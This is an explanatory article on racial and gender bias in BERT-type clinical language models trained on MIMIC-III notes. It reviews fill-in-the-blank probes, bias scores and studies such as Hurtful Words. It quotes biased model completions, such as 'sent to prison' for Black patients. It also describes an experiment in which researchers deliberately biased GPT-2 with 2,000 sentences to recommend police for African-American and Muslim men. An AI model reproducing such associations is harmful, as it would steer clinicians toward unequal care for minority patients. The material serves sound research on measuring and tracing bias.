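# Racial bias in clinical language models trained on MIMIC-III notes, and how the race word changes predicted care

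## How clinical language models are built from hospital notes

A clinical language model is a program that turns the text of medical records into numbers. A second, usually smaller program can then use those numbers to predict something about the patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying in hospital. Since 2019, most openly available clinical language models have been versions of BERT, a design Google researchers published in 2018. Most of them learned clinical English from the intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III, a research database from one hospital in Boston. The notes can state a patient's race, and the doctors and nurses who wrote them worked in a health system that treats patients of different races differently. Researchers have therefore tested whether the models' outputs change with race, and found that some do. Finding the cause is harder, because a model goes through several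 rounds of training on different texts, and any round can introduce a bias.

### Learning by predicting hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT with a fill-in-the-blank exercise that needs no human labels. For example, the training software might hide the word "chest" in "82 yo [year-old] man admitted with chest pain and shortness of breath". The model uses the words on both sides of the gap to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the hidden word. If "chest" gets 0.60, the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.5; at 0.01, it would be about 4.6. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (110 million in the standard size) to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words.

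The software picks 15% of the word pieces in each passage. It replaces 80% of those with a blank and 10% with random pieces, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't blank every chosen piece because the text the finished model processes never contains blanks. BERT's original training also had the model predict whether one passage followed another in the source document.

This procedure does not separate medical knowledge from other patterns in the text. The hidden word may be "man" or "black", and the model then learns whatever patterns in the surrounding words predict a patient's sex or race. When the hidden word is a diagnosis and the race word is visible, the race word is one more clue for predicting the diagnosis.

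BERT's vocabulary lacks many medical terms, so it builds them from fragments. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, which BERT splits into four pieces (na-lo-xon-e). If the software hides only one piece, the model can easily guess it from the other three. Whole-word masking, a refinement that matters for the models below, hides all four together, so the model has to predict the word from its context alone.

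### Three stages of training

A clinical model is usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, the model does the hidden-word exercise on a large collection of general or scientific text. In further pretraining, it continues the exercise on clinical notes. In task training, it learns from labelled records to predict the label, such as whether the patient died.

Strictly speaking, fine-tuning means task training, but "fine-tuned on MIMIC-III" can also mean further pretraining. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) use "fine-tuned" for both in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*. As recently as November 2025, *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* described their model as "a fine-tuned version of BERT on clinical notes", although the training was further pretraining, without labels.

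Task training can either adjust every number in the language model, as Devlin and colleagues did, or leave the model frozen. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) froze it in *Hurtful Words*, which was, to their knowledge, the first study to show that BERT models trained on clinical notes perform differently across patient groups. They combined the model's numerical summary of each stretch of text with the patient's age and three standard scores of illness severity, then trained a small network on the result for 57 prediction tasks. Freezing helps trace a bias because task training cannot change what the language model associates with race, although the small network can still learn to use those associations.

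If a finished system misses more cases of heart failure among Black patients than among white ones, the fault could lie in the pretraining text, the hospital notes or the labels. The pretraining text may have associated the illness with one group. The hospital notes may describe its symptoms less fully for Black patients, which would affect both further pretraining and the records the system later has to classify. The labels may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from codes that the hospital's billing department assigned after each stay, and treated them as correct. If doctors had overlooked the illness more often in Black patients, the codes would contain the same error and the system would learn to repeat it. These faults need different repairs, since replacing the starting model, for example, would not correct the labels.

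### MIMIC-III and its patients

MIMIC-III covers patients admitted to critical care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adults with 49,785 hospital admissions, and 7,870 newborns. The median age of the adults was 65.8 years, and 11.5% of their admissions ended in death. Because these patients are very sick and mostly older, their notes are not typical of medical writing. Any researcher who completes a course on protecting human subjects and signs a data use agreement can obtain the notes, which probably explains much of the database's popularity.

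Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, counted 2,021,411 free-text notes in MIMIC-III, or just over a billion word pieces. They include nursing notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Before release, the curators removed names, addresses and telephone numbers and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, so that every stay appears to fall between 2100 and 2200. Race remained in a database field and in the text of the notes.

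The patients in the datasets used for prediction are mostly white. Zhang and colleagues selected 15,892 records to predict death in hospital, of which 80.9% belonged to white patients and 83.3% to English speakers. They used 30,598 records to predict diagnoses, 81.0% of them from white patients. The first set therefore has only about 3,000 records from all other patients, including those set aside for testing. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all records, so even if the notes contain no prejudice, a model can achieve a low average penalty while fitting the smaller groups badly.

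Alsentzer and colleagues list their model's reliance on notes from a single hospital as a limitation, since care practices differ considerably between institutions. The limitation also applies to language, because phrasing habits from a few Boston wards can end up in models that researchers elsewhere download and use.

### Disparities in care that a model could copy

Pain relief is among the best-documented examples. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* (Brunson, Miller and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 4.7 million encounters between US emergency crews and patients from 2019 to 2021. Among injured patients with a high pain score, Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to receive a painkiller. Crews were also less likely to record a pain score at all for patients from minority groups. These missing scores may matter as much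 for a language model as the untreated pain, because a record without a pain score can look like that of a patient in little pain.

Studies of emergency departments have consistently found that Black, Asian and Hispanic patients receive opioids less often, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication*, but national studies of Black patients in primary care have had conflicting results. *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference* cites research that attributes roughly 60% of the Black–white gap in opioid prescriptions for back pain to discrimination by individual providers.

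The care recorded in MIMIC-III also differs by race. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, compared 1,214 hospital stays of Black patients with 9,987 of white patients, all of which ended in death, hospice care or a skilled nursing facility. The median time on a breathing machine was 832 minutes (nearly 14 hours) longer for Black patients (p = 0.005). The difference for drugs that raise blood pressure was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the groups, and the Black patients were younger, with a median age of 71 against 78. Longer ventilation near death is not necessarily better care, because it can mean a painful end with little benefit. A model that copied both this pattern and the undertreatment of Black patients' pain would suggest too little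 pain relief and too much intensive care for them, so tests for bias need to look for both.

Boag and colleagues also ran software that scores the emotional tone of text, and notes on the median Black patient scored as more negative than those on the median white patient (p = 0.007). A second measure, trained using notes that mentioned refusal of treatment, estimated each patient's mistrust from charted details such as agitation and restraint. It was also higher for Black patients (p = 0.003), while a similar measure built around autopsies showed no significant difference. These scores are crude, and none of them shows that a note was unfair to its patient. But a model that learns by predicting hidden words picks up patterns such as tone, even where the treatment was the same.

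### The main models and their training text

The BERT models in this field share most of their design and differ mainly in their training text. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) took Google's trained BERT and trained it further on papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. In *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained a model from scratch on scientific papers, using a new vocabulary built from those papers. That vocabulary overlaps with BERT's by only 42%. Gu and colleagues objected that SciBERT's papers included computer science, and trained PubMedBERT on biomedical text alone.

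| Model | Starting point | Text added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and books (0.8 billion) |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words); in some versions also full articles (13.5 billion) |
| SciBERT | None, in the versions with its own vocabulary | 1.14 million full papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science (3.17 billion word pieces) |
| PubMedBERT | None | PubMed text only |
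| Public Clinical BERT | BERT or BioBERT | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes, or the discharge summaries alone |
| Baseline clinical BERT | SciBERT | MIMIC-III notes, without outpatient notes |

The first four models were not trained on hospital notes. One of them, SciBERT, produced the best-known example in this literature, in which changing the race word changes "sent to hospital" to "sent to prison". That example therefore does not show bias learned from hospital notes.

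Alsentzer and colleagues released Clinical BERT publicly because training it had taken 17 to 18 days on one graphics processor, more computing time than some laboratories had. Training on hospital notes clearly helped. The version that started from BioBERT reached 82.7% accuracy on a test of reasoning about clinical sentences, compared with 80.8% for BioBERT itself and 77.6% for BERT.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless trained their own, which they call baseline clinical BERT. They gave three reasons. SciBERT had beaten BioBERT on several benchmarks, no existing clinical model used whole-word masking, and the existing models handled the gaps left by removed names and dates badly, either keeping the placeholders as raw text or deleting them. The recipe ran as follows:

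1. Start from SciBERT and keep its vocabulary.
2. Drop outpatient notes, which cannot be linked to details such as a patient's insurance.
3. Replace each placeholder with a marker for its type, so that all removed dates become the same identifier token.
4. Split the notes into sentences, and join short ones to their neighbours until each sequence has at least 20 word pieces.
5. Train with whole-word masking for one epoch (one full pass through the data) on inputs of 128 word pieces, about 8 million samples, and then for one epoch on inputs of 512, about 4 million samples.

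With these settings, baseline clinical BERT processed up to 3 billion word pieces of hospital text. That is roughly five times as many as public Clinical BERT, which trained for 150,000 steps on 32 inputs of at most 128 pieces each. The two models also started from different models, so either or both of these differences could explain a difference in how they respond to a race word. Baseline clinical BERT is SciBERT with further pretraining on hospital notes, so comparing those two comes much closer to isolating the effect of the notes.

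As Gu and colleagues point out, further pretraining may also fail to undo a poor starting point completely, because it adjusts the model in small steps from its existing state. They were writing about accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to bias, so an association learned from scientific papers could remain after two passes through the hospital notes.

### What these models still do

Much of the research interest has moved to large generative models, which write text. Small BERT-type models, called encoders, remain common for sorting documents, extracting facts from them and finding relevant ones, because they are fast and need little computing power. Sounack and colleagues list clinical decision support, analyses of how hospitals deliver care and selecting patients for trials among the uses of such language processing. Encoders also retrieve the passages that larger generative models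 use to compose answers, so a bias in the encoder could influence an answer without being visible in it.

Researchers still routinely use the old models. In June 2026 *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* used the BioBERT-based version of public Clinical BERT to process its clinical notes. A month earlier, *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* tested the same model for detecting dementia from what people say. Both are research systems, so they are not evidence that hospitals rely on the model to care for patients.

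Newer encoders remove some of the technical limits. BERT can take in only 512 word pieces at once, so a long note must be split. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) describes a model that accepts 8,192 and was trained on PubMed abstracts, medical codes and hospital notes. On a test of recognising patients' conditions from MIMIC-III notes, the smaller version of BioClinical ModernBERT scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 25.8 for public Clinical BERT. The source of the clinical text has changed much less. Sounack and colleagues gathered 20 clinical datasets from several countries to avoid depending on one institution, but over 95% of their clinical text still came from MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, which draws on the same Boston hospital.

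## Changing the race word in a fill-in-the-blank sentence

A BERT-type model learns by filling in blanks, so the simplest test for racial bias is to have it fill in a blank in a sentence that contains a race word. A researcher records the model's most probable answer, then changes only the race word and records the answer again. Any difference between the two answers must come from that word. The test needs no labels or patient outcomes, but it can't show where the model learned the association, and the best-known result of this kind is easy to attribute to the wrong training text.

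### The violent patient and the five race words

Zhang and colleagues adapted a sentence from a real MIMIC-III note to read "pt became belligerent and violent . sent to", followed by two blanks ("pt" is shorthand for "patient"). They placed five race words in front of it, one at a time. The model completed the sentence as "sent to hospital" when the race word was "caucasian" or "white", and as "sent to prison" when it was "african", "african american" or "black".

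An appendix describes the procedure in a few lines. The researchers added the usual start and end markers to the input and had the model predict the next two word pieces, which they describe as the course of action. In all five versions, the model put a full stop in the second blank, so its predictions differed only in the first. With only two blanks, the model could not have given a longer answer such as "the psychiatric ward".

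The five race words cover only two groups. The model's answer stays the same when one term for a group replaces another, which is a useful check. But the figure includes no Asian or Hispanic patient. It also has no version of the sentence without a race word, so readers can't tell whether "black" moved the model towards "prison", or whether "prison" was its usual answer and "white" moved it away.

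### Which model gave the answer

The test used SciBERT before any training on hospital notes, so only the sentence came from MIMIC-III. Zhang and colleagues name SciBERT in the figure, its caption and the appendix, and in their conclusion they describe the model as "trained in scientific text". Their published code is consistent with this. The user gives the sentence-completion script the folder that holds SciBERT, and according to the instructions, the script runs independently of all the earlier steps, including the one that trains baseline clinical BERT.

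It is still easy to mistakenly connect the figure about prison with the hospital notes. The abstract describes training BERT on MIMIC-III, then immediately introduces a fill-in-the-blank method that uses text from real clinical notes. The introduction describes baseline clinical BERT just before presenting the example. The figure also misleadingly prints the slot for the race word in the double-asterisk brackets that MIMIC-III uses for removed names and dates.

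Clear published cases of the mistake are hard to find. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites the study for a different result, that BERT models trained on scientific text and clinical notes favour majority groups in many prediction tasks. This fairly describes the study's main experiments and leaves out the prison example.

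Removing prejudiced passages from MIMIC-III, or collecting notes from a different hospital, would not change SciBERT's answer, because SciBERT learned it from scientific papers. Most of those papers were biomedical, and biomedical research includes studies of violence and of prisoners' health, in which Black Americans appear often because the United States imprisons them at a higher rate. These studies may be the source of the association, but this is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues did not trace it to particular texts.

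### What a single top answer can establish

In at least one sentence, changing only the race word can change SciBERT's most probable completion from "hospital" to "prison". The example doesn't show how often this happens. The caption and the appendix refer to "templates", but the paper prints only one and gives no count of how many sentences the team tried or how many completions changed with race. Zhang and colleagues call it a motivating example and a qualitative examination, which seems right.

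The size of the effect is also unknown, because the figure gives the top answer without its probability. If SciBERT gave "hospital" a probability of 0.21 and "prison" 0.20 for the white patient, and the reverse for the Black patient, the two words would be nearly tied, and some other small change of wording might also switch the answer. If the probabilities were instead 0.90 and 0.01, the association would be very strong, but the figure would look the same.

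The next step is to run the same five sentences through baseline clinical BERT to see whether training on the hospital notes strengthened, weakened or did not change the association. Zhang and colleagues released that model, and the script is short, but no one appears to have published this test.

The outcome is also hard to guess. In intensive-care notes, "sent to" probably comes before words such as "lab" or "CT" far more often than before "prison". After two passes through such notes, the model might fill in "lab" for all five race words. The figure would then show no difference, even if "prison" remained several times more probable after "black" than after "white". A useful rerun would therefore have to use many sentences and report the probabilities of both words for every version of each sentence, including one with no race word.

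### From a completion to a decision

SciBERT was completing a sentence, not making a treatment decision. It had only one line of information about the patient and no training in choosing between options. None of the 57 prediction tasks in the same study concerned where to send a violent patient.

*Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes the significance of biases in language models as "less apparent" when the task is assessing risk or making a diagnosis from notes than when the system converses. It then gives an example of how such biases could cause harm. If clinicians use more negative language about Black patients than about comparable patients of other races, a BERT model trained to predict violence from notes would learn to rely on that language. The same risk score would then correspond to different real risks for Black patients and for others. This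 could happen even if the notes never mention race, so a test that only swaps race words would miss it.

The prison example would matter more directly if a system displayed such an answer as advice. Adam and colleagues tested a similar case. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and to choose between medical help and the police. Some participants received advice from GPT-2, an older generative model that the team had deliberately biased with 2,000 short example sentences to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

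Without advice, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were no higher for African-American men than for white men (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.17). When the biased model's output was a direct recommendation, the odds were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (1.06 to 2.25). When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the difference was no longer clear (1.12, 0.76 to 1.65). The team built the bias into the model, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such models are. Medical training was not enough to keep a biased model from influencing clinicians' decisions, and the wording of the advice made a large difference.

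### Diagnoses from models with and without hospital notes

Comparing how several models complete the same sentences is a better way to find the source of a bias, provided that some were trained on hospital notes and others were not. Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023), in *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, did this with four models. The BioBERT-based version of public Clinical BERT and Clinical-Longformer were trained on MIMIC-III, while BERT and BioBERT were not. Clinical-Longformer is a related model for long documents, trained on about two million MIMIC-III notes.

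For their sentences, Kim and colleagues started from PICO, a scheme in evidence-based medicine for framing a question by patient, intervention, comparison and outcome. They rewrote such questions as ten plain statements, such as "[X] is diagnosed with", "[X] suffers from" and "[X] is in pain due to", each ending in a blank. In place of X they put words for a group:

- for race, "White American", "African American", "American Indian", "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian"
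- for gender, "woman", "female" and "she", or "man", "male" and "he"
- for age, "young person" and "junior", or "old person" and "senior"

The sentences contain no symptoms or medical history, so the group word is the only information about the patient that the model can use. For each group, Kim and colleagues added up each illness's score over the ten sentences, then compared the resulting lists of illnesses.

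They measure bias by how little two lists of illnesses overlap. If one list has *a* illnesses, the other has *b*, and *n* appear on both, the overlap is 2*n*/(*a* + *b*). Two lists of seven with five illnesses in common score 10/14, or 0.71. A score of 1 means the model named the same illnesses for both groups, and a lower score means more bias. For race, the published figure is the average over all ten pairs of groups.

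| Model | Trained on MIMIC-III notes | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.900 | 0.710 | 0.791 |
| BioBERT | No | 0.815 | 0.909 | 0.685 |
| Public Clinical BERT | Yes | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Yes | 0.778 | 0.900 | 0.680 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that the biomedical models are less biased than BERT by gender but more biased by race and age. Public Clinical BERT is essentially BioBERT with further training on hospital notes, and the two models (second and third rows) have almost the same race score, 0.685 and 0.681. Nearly all of the drop from BERT's 0.791 already appears in BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers but no MIMIC-III notes. So on this measure, the increase in racial bias came with the scientific text. The prison example also comes from a model trained on scientific text, although the two tests measure different things.

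The average hides some differences between models. For Black and white Americans, the pair of most concern in this literature, the overlap fell from 0.714 in BioBERT to 0.600 in public Clinical BERT, so the lists became less alike after training on the notes. In Clinical-Longformer, which was also trained on the notes, it was 0.839. Each list has only seven illnesses, so one more or one fewer in common changes the score by 0.14. Kim and colleagues report no margins of error, so neither the fall nor the near-identical averages are strong evidence.

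The overlap score also ignores order. BioBERT's top three illnesses were malaria, pneumonia and tuberculosis for white Americans, and malaria, tuberculosis and pneumonia for African Americans, which would count as a perfect match. BERT had the best race score of the four, yet its top answer was cancer for every racial group except African Americans, for whom it was depression, followed by AIDS.

Predictions varied more with the model than with the race word. BioBERT ranked malaria first for all five racial groups, and Clinical-Longformer ranked diabetes first for all five. Public Clinical BERT ranked pneumonia first for every group except Asians, for whom it ranked anxiety first. Kim and colleagues took the generally high overlaps as a sign that the biomedical models only weakly associate illness with racial group, but warned that other sentences might give different results.

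### Heart disease and catheterization

Kim and colleagues then looked for two biases that earlier research had found among doctors. Doctors tend to think coronary artery disease is less likely in women and younger patients. Women and Black patients are also less likely to receive cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels to find or treat a problem. The team tested whether predictions of the disease varied with gender and age, and whether predictions of the procedure varied with gender and race. They did not test whether predictions of the disease varied with race.

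The first measure replaces the person with a blank in sentences such as "___ needs cardiac catheterization" and records the probability the model gives to the words for each group. The second comes from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences for measuring stereotypes. It leaves the group word visible, hides each of the other words in turn, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means the model gives the rest of the sentence a higher probability for that group.

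| Sentences about | Group | Probability of the group words | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Female | 0.0000858 | −65.072 |
| | Male | 0.0000608 | −64.076 |
| | Young | 0.00000729 | −74.702 |
| | Old | 0.00000419 | −68.800 |
| Cardiac catheterization | Female | 0.00000414 | −80.631 |
| | Male | 0.00000962 | −80.864 |
| | White | 0.0000000907 | −89.210 |
| | Black | 0.0000000250 | −87.816 |

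The two measures disagree in every comparison. For coronary disease, the CrowS-Pairs scores are higher for men and older people, which matches the doctors' assumption, but the probabilities are higher for women and younger people. For catheterization, the probabilities match the known disparity. The words for white patients are 3.6 times as probable as those for Black patients, and the words for men are 2.3 times as probable as those for women. But the CrowS-Pairs scores are slightly higher for women and clearly higher for Black patients.

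One problem with the first measure is that it doesn't correct for some words being more common than others. A model might give "White American" a higher probability than "African American" whatever the sentence was about. The log-probability bias scores that Zhang and colleagues used for gender do correct for this. Kim and colleagues also wrote each statement in a negative form, such as "does not need cardiac catheterization", but the table gives one number per group without separating the two forms. A model that strongly linked white patients with needing the procedure could in principle get similar numbers to one that linked them with not needing it.

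The scores are not broken down by model, which is the larger gap when tracing where a bias came from. Readers can't tell whether the two models trained on MIMIC-III behaved differently from the two that weren't. Kim and colleagues' results support their modest conclusion that researchers should use more than one measure.

### Race words in a model trained on MIMIC-III

The closest study to the missing rerun is Soetan (2026), *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, which tested public Clinical BERT on 98 sentences taken from MIMIC-III notes. One of them, "The [X] patient became ___ when attempts were made to reposition them", is quite close to the sentence about the belligerent patient. Soetan replaced [X] with eight combinations of race and gender, such as "black male", and compared the probabilities of chosen words in the blank with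 those for a white man.

"Agitated" was less probable for Black women (p = 0.004) and Black men (p = 0.008) than for white men, and more probable for Hispanic men (p = 0.031). The result for Black patients is the opposite of what one would expect from the prison example. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" were also less probable for Black patients of both sexes. Soetan interprets this as the model portraying Black patients as passive.

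These results are based on few sentences: the published statistics for "agitated" correspond to only nine sentences. Comparing seven groups with white men on 16 target words also meant up to 112 tests, of which five or six would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. The results for "requested" and "agreed" are stronger, with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.002.

Soetan argues from a comparison with word counts that most of the bias arose inside the model rather than coming from the notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in white patients' notes, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings contradicted the word counts in this way, although the paper's tables of significant results list only 17.

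There are good reasons to doubt the argument. The counts seem to come from a very small sample. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17 per 10,000, which is the rate for a single occurrence in about 2,400 words. MIMIC-III has about a billion words. Soetan also sorted the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, which the model never saw. The model could learn only from race words in the text, and many notes on Black patients may not contain one.

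More importantly, the comparison allows for only two possible sources of an association, the hospital notes and the model itself. An association that does not match the notes may be left over from the general and biomedical text used to train public Clinical BERT's starting model. Running the same 98 sentences through BioBERT would help settle this, but Soetan did not do so. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that another study, by Xie and colleagues, found little bias within ClinicalBERT itself but differences between groups when they applied it to real-world data.

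The notes contain racial associations that a model could learn. Cobert (2024) examined intensive-care notes from two hospitals: Beth Israel Deaconess, for the same years as MIMIC-III, and the University of California, San Francisco, for 2012 to 2022. The study represented each word by the words that appear near it, then measured how similar the contexts of two words were. In the Boston notes, words for Black patients had contexts more like those of violent words than words for white patients did. In the San Francisco notes, the pattern was reversed. The two sets of notes differ in both place and period, so either could explain the reversal. Further pretraining on the Boston notes could reinforce a link between Black patients and violence that SciBERT had already learned from scientific papers, while the same training on the San Francisco notes might weaken it.

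## Gender associations before and after training on MIMIC-III notes

To see what hospital notes add to a model, Zhang and colleagues compared SciBERT with baseline clinical BERT, the same model after training on the notes. Their test covered gender, not race. For eight medical topics, they measured how much mentioning the topic changed the probability of words for men and for women. The genders differed significantly in two topics before the training and in seven after it, and all seven differences favoured men. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the male majority in the notes, but their figures fit that explanation poorly.

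### The log-probability bias score

The score comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. It corrects for some words being more probable than others whatever the sentence is about, by comparing the model's prediction with what it would have predicted anyway:

1. Write a sentence with a place for a gendered word and a place for the attribute of interest, such as a job or an illness.
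2. Blank out the gendered word, leave the attribute visible, and record the probability the model gives to the gendered word.
3. Blank out both, and record the probability of the same gendered word again.
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

For an illness, this gives

score = log [ P(gendered word, illness stated) / P(gendered word, illness hidden) ]

The score is zero if mentioning the illness does not change the probability of the gendered word, positive if it raises that probability, and negative if it lowers it.

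One of Zhang and colleagues' sentences is "this is a 45 yo [GEND] with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" means past medical history). Suppose a model gives "woman" a probability of 0.30 when the illness is blank and 0.126 when "diabetes" is visible. The ratio is 0.42, and its natural logarithm is about −0.87.

Kurita and colleagues call the result for one word the "increased log probability score" and use "log probability bias score" for the difference between two words, such as "he" and "she". Zhang and colleagues use "log probability bias score" for the separate scores of men and women. Subtracting one column of their table from the other gives the bias score as Kurita and colleagues define it.

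The algorithm printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper is also hard to follow. Read literally, it inserts the illness before calculating the baseline probability, then inserts the gendered word before calculating the second. Because the sentence would already contain the answer, the second probability would usually be close to 1 and almost every score would be positive. But 11 of the 32 published scores are negative. Zhang and colleagues also describe the scores as adjusted for the model's prior probability, and their instructions for the released code refer to the procedure of Kurita and colleagues. The printed algorithm therefore probably contains a notation error, and the four steps above are the better guide.

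### What changed for diabetes

For diabetes, SciBERT's scores, averaged over many sentences, were 0.100 for men and 0.251 for women. If the logarithms are natural, which the paper doesn't specify, mentioning diabetes typically multiplied the probability of a male word by about 1.11 and of a female word by about 1.29. SciBERT associated diabetes slightly more with women, but the difference was not significant.

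After training on the notes, the scores were 0.205 for men and −0.865 for women, so mentioning diabetes now multiplied the probability of a male word by 1.23 and of a female word by 0.42. Most of the change was in the female score. Mentioning diabetes lowered the ratio of male to female probability by 14% in SciBERT but nearly tripled it in baseline clinical BERT.

The scores measure a change in probability, and the paper doesn't report the starting values, so they can't show that the model would fill the blank with "man". For example, if the model gave a female word a probability of 0.60 and a male word 0.20 while the illness was hidden, both would be at about 0.25 after diabetes was mentioned. The scores therefore can't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that the model moved to "almost exclusively predicting male-gendered pronouns".

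### All eight topics

The table gives the scores for every topic. An asterisk marks a significant difference between men and women (p < 0.01). The shift towards men is the increase in the difference between the scores (male minus female) from SciBERT to baseline clinical BERT. The last column is the share of men among patients whose discharge notes mention the topic.

| Topic | SciBERT: men | SciBERT: women | Baseline clinical BERT: men | Baseline clinical BERT: women | Shift towards men | Men among patients |
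|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 0.202 | 0.313 | 0.021* | −0.515* | 0.65 | 57.4% |
| Heart disease | 0.204* | 0.333* | 0.264* | −0.352* | 0.75 | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.205* | −0.865* | 1.22 | 56.3% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.070 | 0.032 | −0.636* | −1.357* | 0.68 | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | 1.295 | 2.127 | −0.077 | 0.105 | 0.65 | 56.9% |
| HIV | 0.129 | 0.317 | 0.616* | −1.247* | 2.05 | 64.6% |
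| Hypertension | 0.413 | 0.437 | 0.440* | −0.402* | 0.87 | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.414* | −0.164* | 0.084* | −0.263* | 0.60 | 48.4% |

SciBERT's scores were higher for women in every topic except "do not resuscitate" orders. Baseline clinical BERT's scores were higher for men in every topic except painkillers, the only one without a significant difference after training. Painkiller scores still moved towards men by about as much as addiction scores did, and they didn't end up higher for men only because SciBERT's had leaned so far towards women.

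The rise from two significant topics to seven partly depends on how many sentences each topic had. Zhang and colleagues used 18,000 for heart disease but only 480 for painkillers. In SciBERT, a difference of 0.13 was significant for heart disease, while one of 0.83 for painkillers was not. Many of the sentences must also be near-copies with a different age or abbreviation, so they aren't thousands of independent observations. The paper cites a version of its statistical test for grouped data but doesn't describe how the team grouped the sentences. The size and direction of the shifts are better evidence than the number of significant topics.

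SciBERT was also at a disadvantage because the test sentences are full of ward shorthand, such as "hx" for history and "htn" for hypertension, which is much rarer in scientific papers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the model became more confident after training on notes. Some of SciBERT's small differences could also show only that it didn't recognise the illness. If so, part of the apparent change comes from the model learning the abbreviations. Repeating the test with the words written out would help separate this effect from a change in gender associations.

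The wording of such sentences can change the score considerably. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, applied the same kind of score to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. With sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]", 22% of positive traits were more strongly associated with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Zhang and colleagues used many more sentences and gave both models the same ones, so a single odd phrase is unlikely to explain all eight shifts, though the exact sizes of those shifts are less reliable.

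### The male majority in the notes

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on the notes moved the model's predictions towards the majority gender. For seven of the eight topics, men outnumber women among the patients whose discharge notes mention the topic. Hypertension fits this account, since about 56% of the patients whose notes mention it are men, and the model moved from almost no gender difference to a clear association with men.

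Women make up 51.6% of patients with mental illness, so the model should have moved towards women or kept SciBERT's existing lean towards them. Instead it moved towards men, and the difference between the scores was significant both before and after training. The result for "do not resuscitate" orders is also hard to explain by the share of patients who are men. That share is only 51.9%, but the final difference between the scores is larger than for heart disease, where 58.7% of patients are men.

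HIV has the highest share of men and the largest shift, and mental illness has the smallest of both. Among the other topics, a higher share of men does not consistently go with a larger shift. Six of the eight shifts are between 0.60 and 0.87, although the share of men in those topics ranges from 48% to 59%. This looks more like a general shift towards men, larger for HIV and diabetes, than like a model learning the gender balance of each illness.

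Another problem with the explanation is that the score divides by the probability of the gendered word when the illness is hidden, so it should cancel out any general tendency to write about men. About 56% of MIMIC-III patients are men. A model that had learned exactly the patients' gender balance, overall and for each illness, would give a female word a probability of 0.44 when the illness is hidden and 0.437 when diabetes is stated. The ratio would be 0.99 and the score almost zero, but the reported ratio is 0.42. For HIV, the expected ratio is 0.80 and the reported ratio is 0.29. For mental illness, the expected ratio is 1.17, an increase, but the reported ratio is 0.77.

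These expected values are rough because they come from counts of patients, while the model learned from text. Zhang and colleagues counted patients by searching discharge notes for keywords, which would also pick up a phrase like "father had diabetes". The model trained on other kinds of notes too, and a patient with fifty notes influenced it more than a patient with one. If men with diabetes had longer records than women with diabetes, the text could link diabetes with men more often than the patient counts suggest. Counting how often gendered words and illnesses occur together in the training sentences would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that.

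The near-uniform shift could also come from the test, for example from the choice of gendered words or from how the model treats a sentence with two blanks. A control topic with no link to gender, such as the day of admission, would help check this. If mentioning it also moved the score towards men by 0.6, most of the table would need a different interpretation.

### When a gender difference is accurate

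A gender association in a medical model may reflect the fact that some illnesses are more common in one gender, and a model that ignored this would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a significant score "does not necessarily imply unintended bias". HIV is the clearest example, since nearly two-thirds of the HIV patients in the notes are men.

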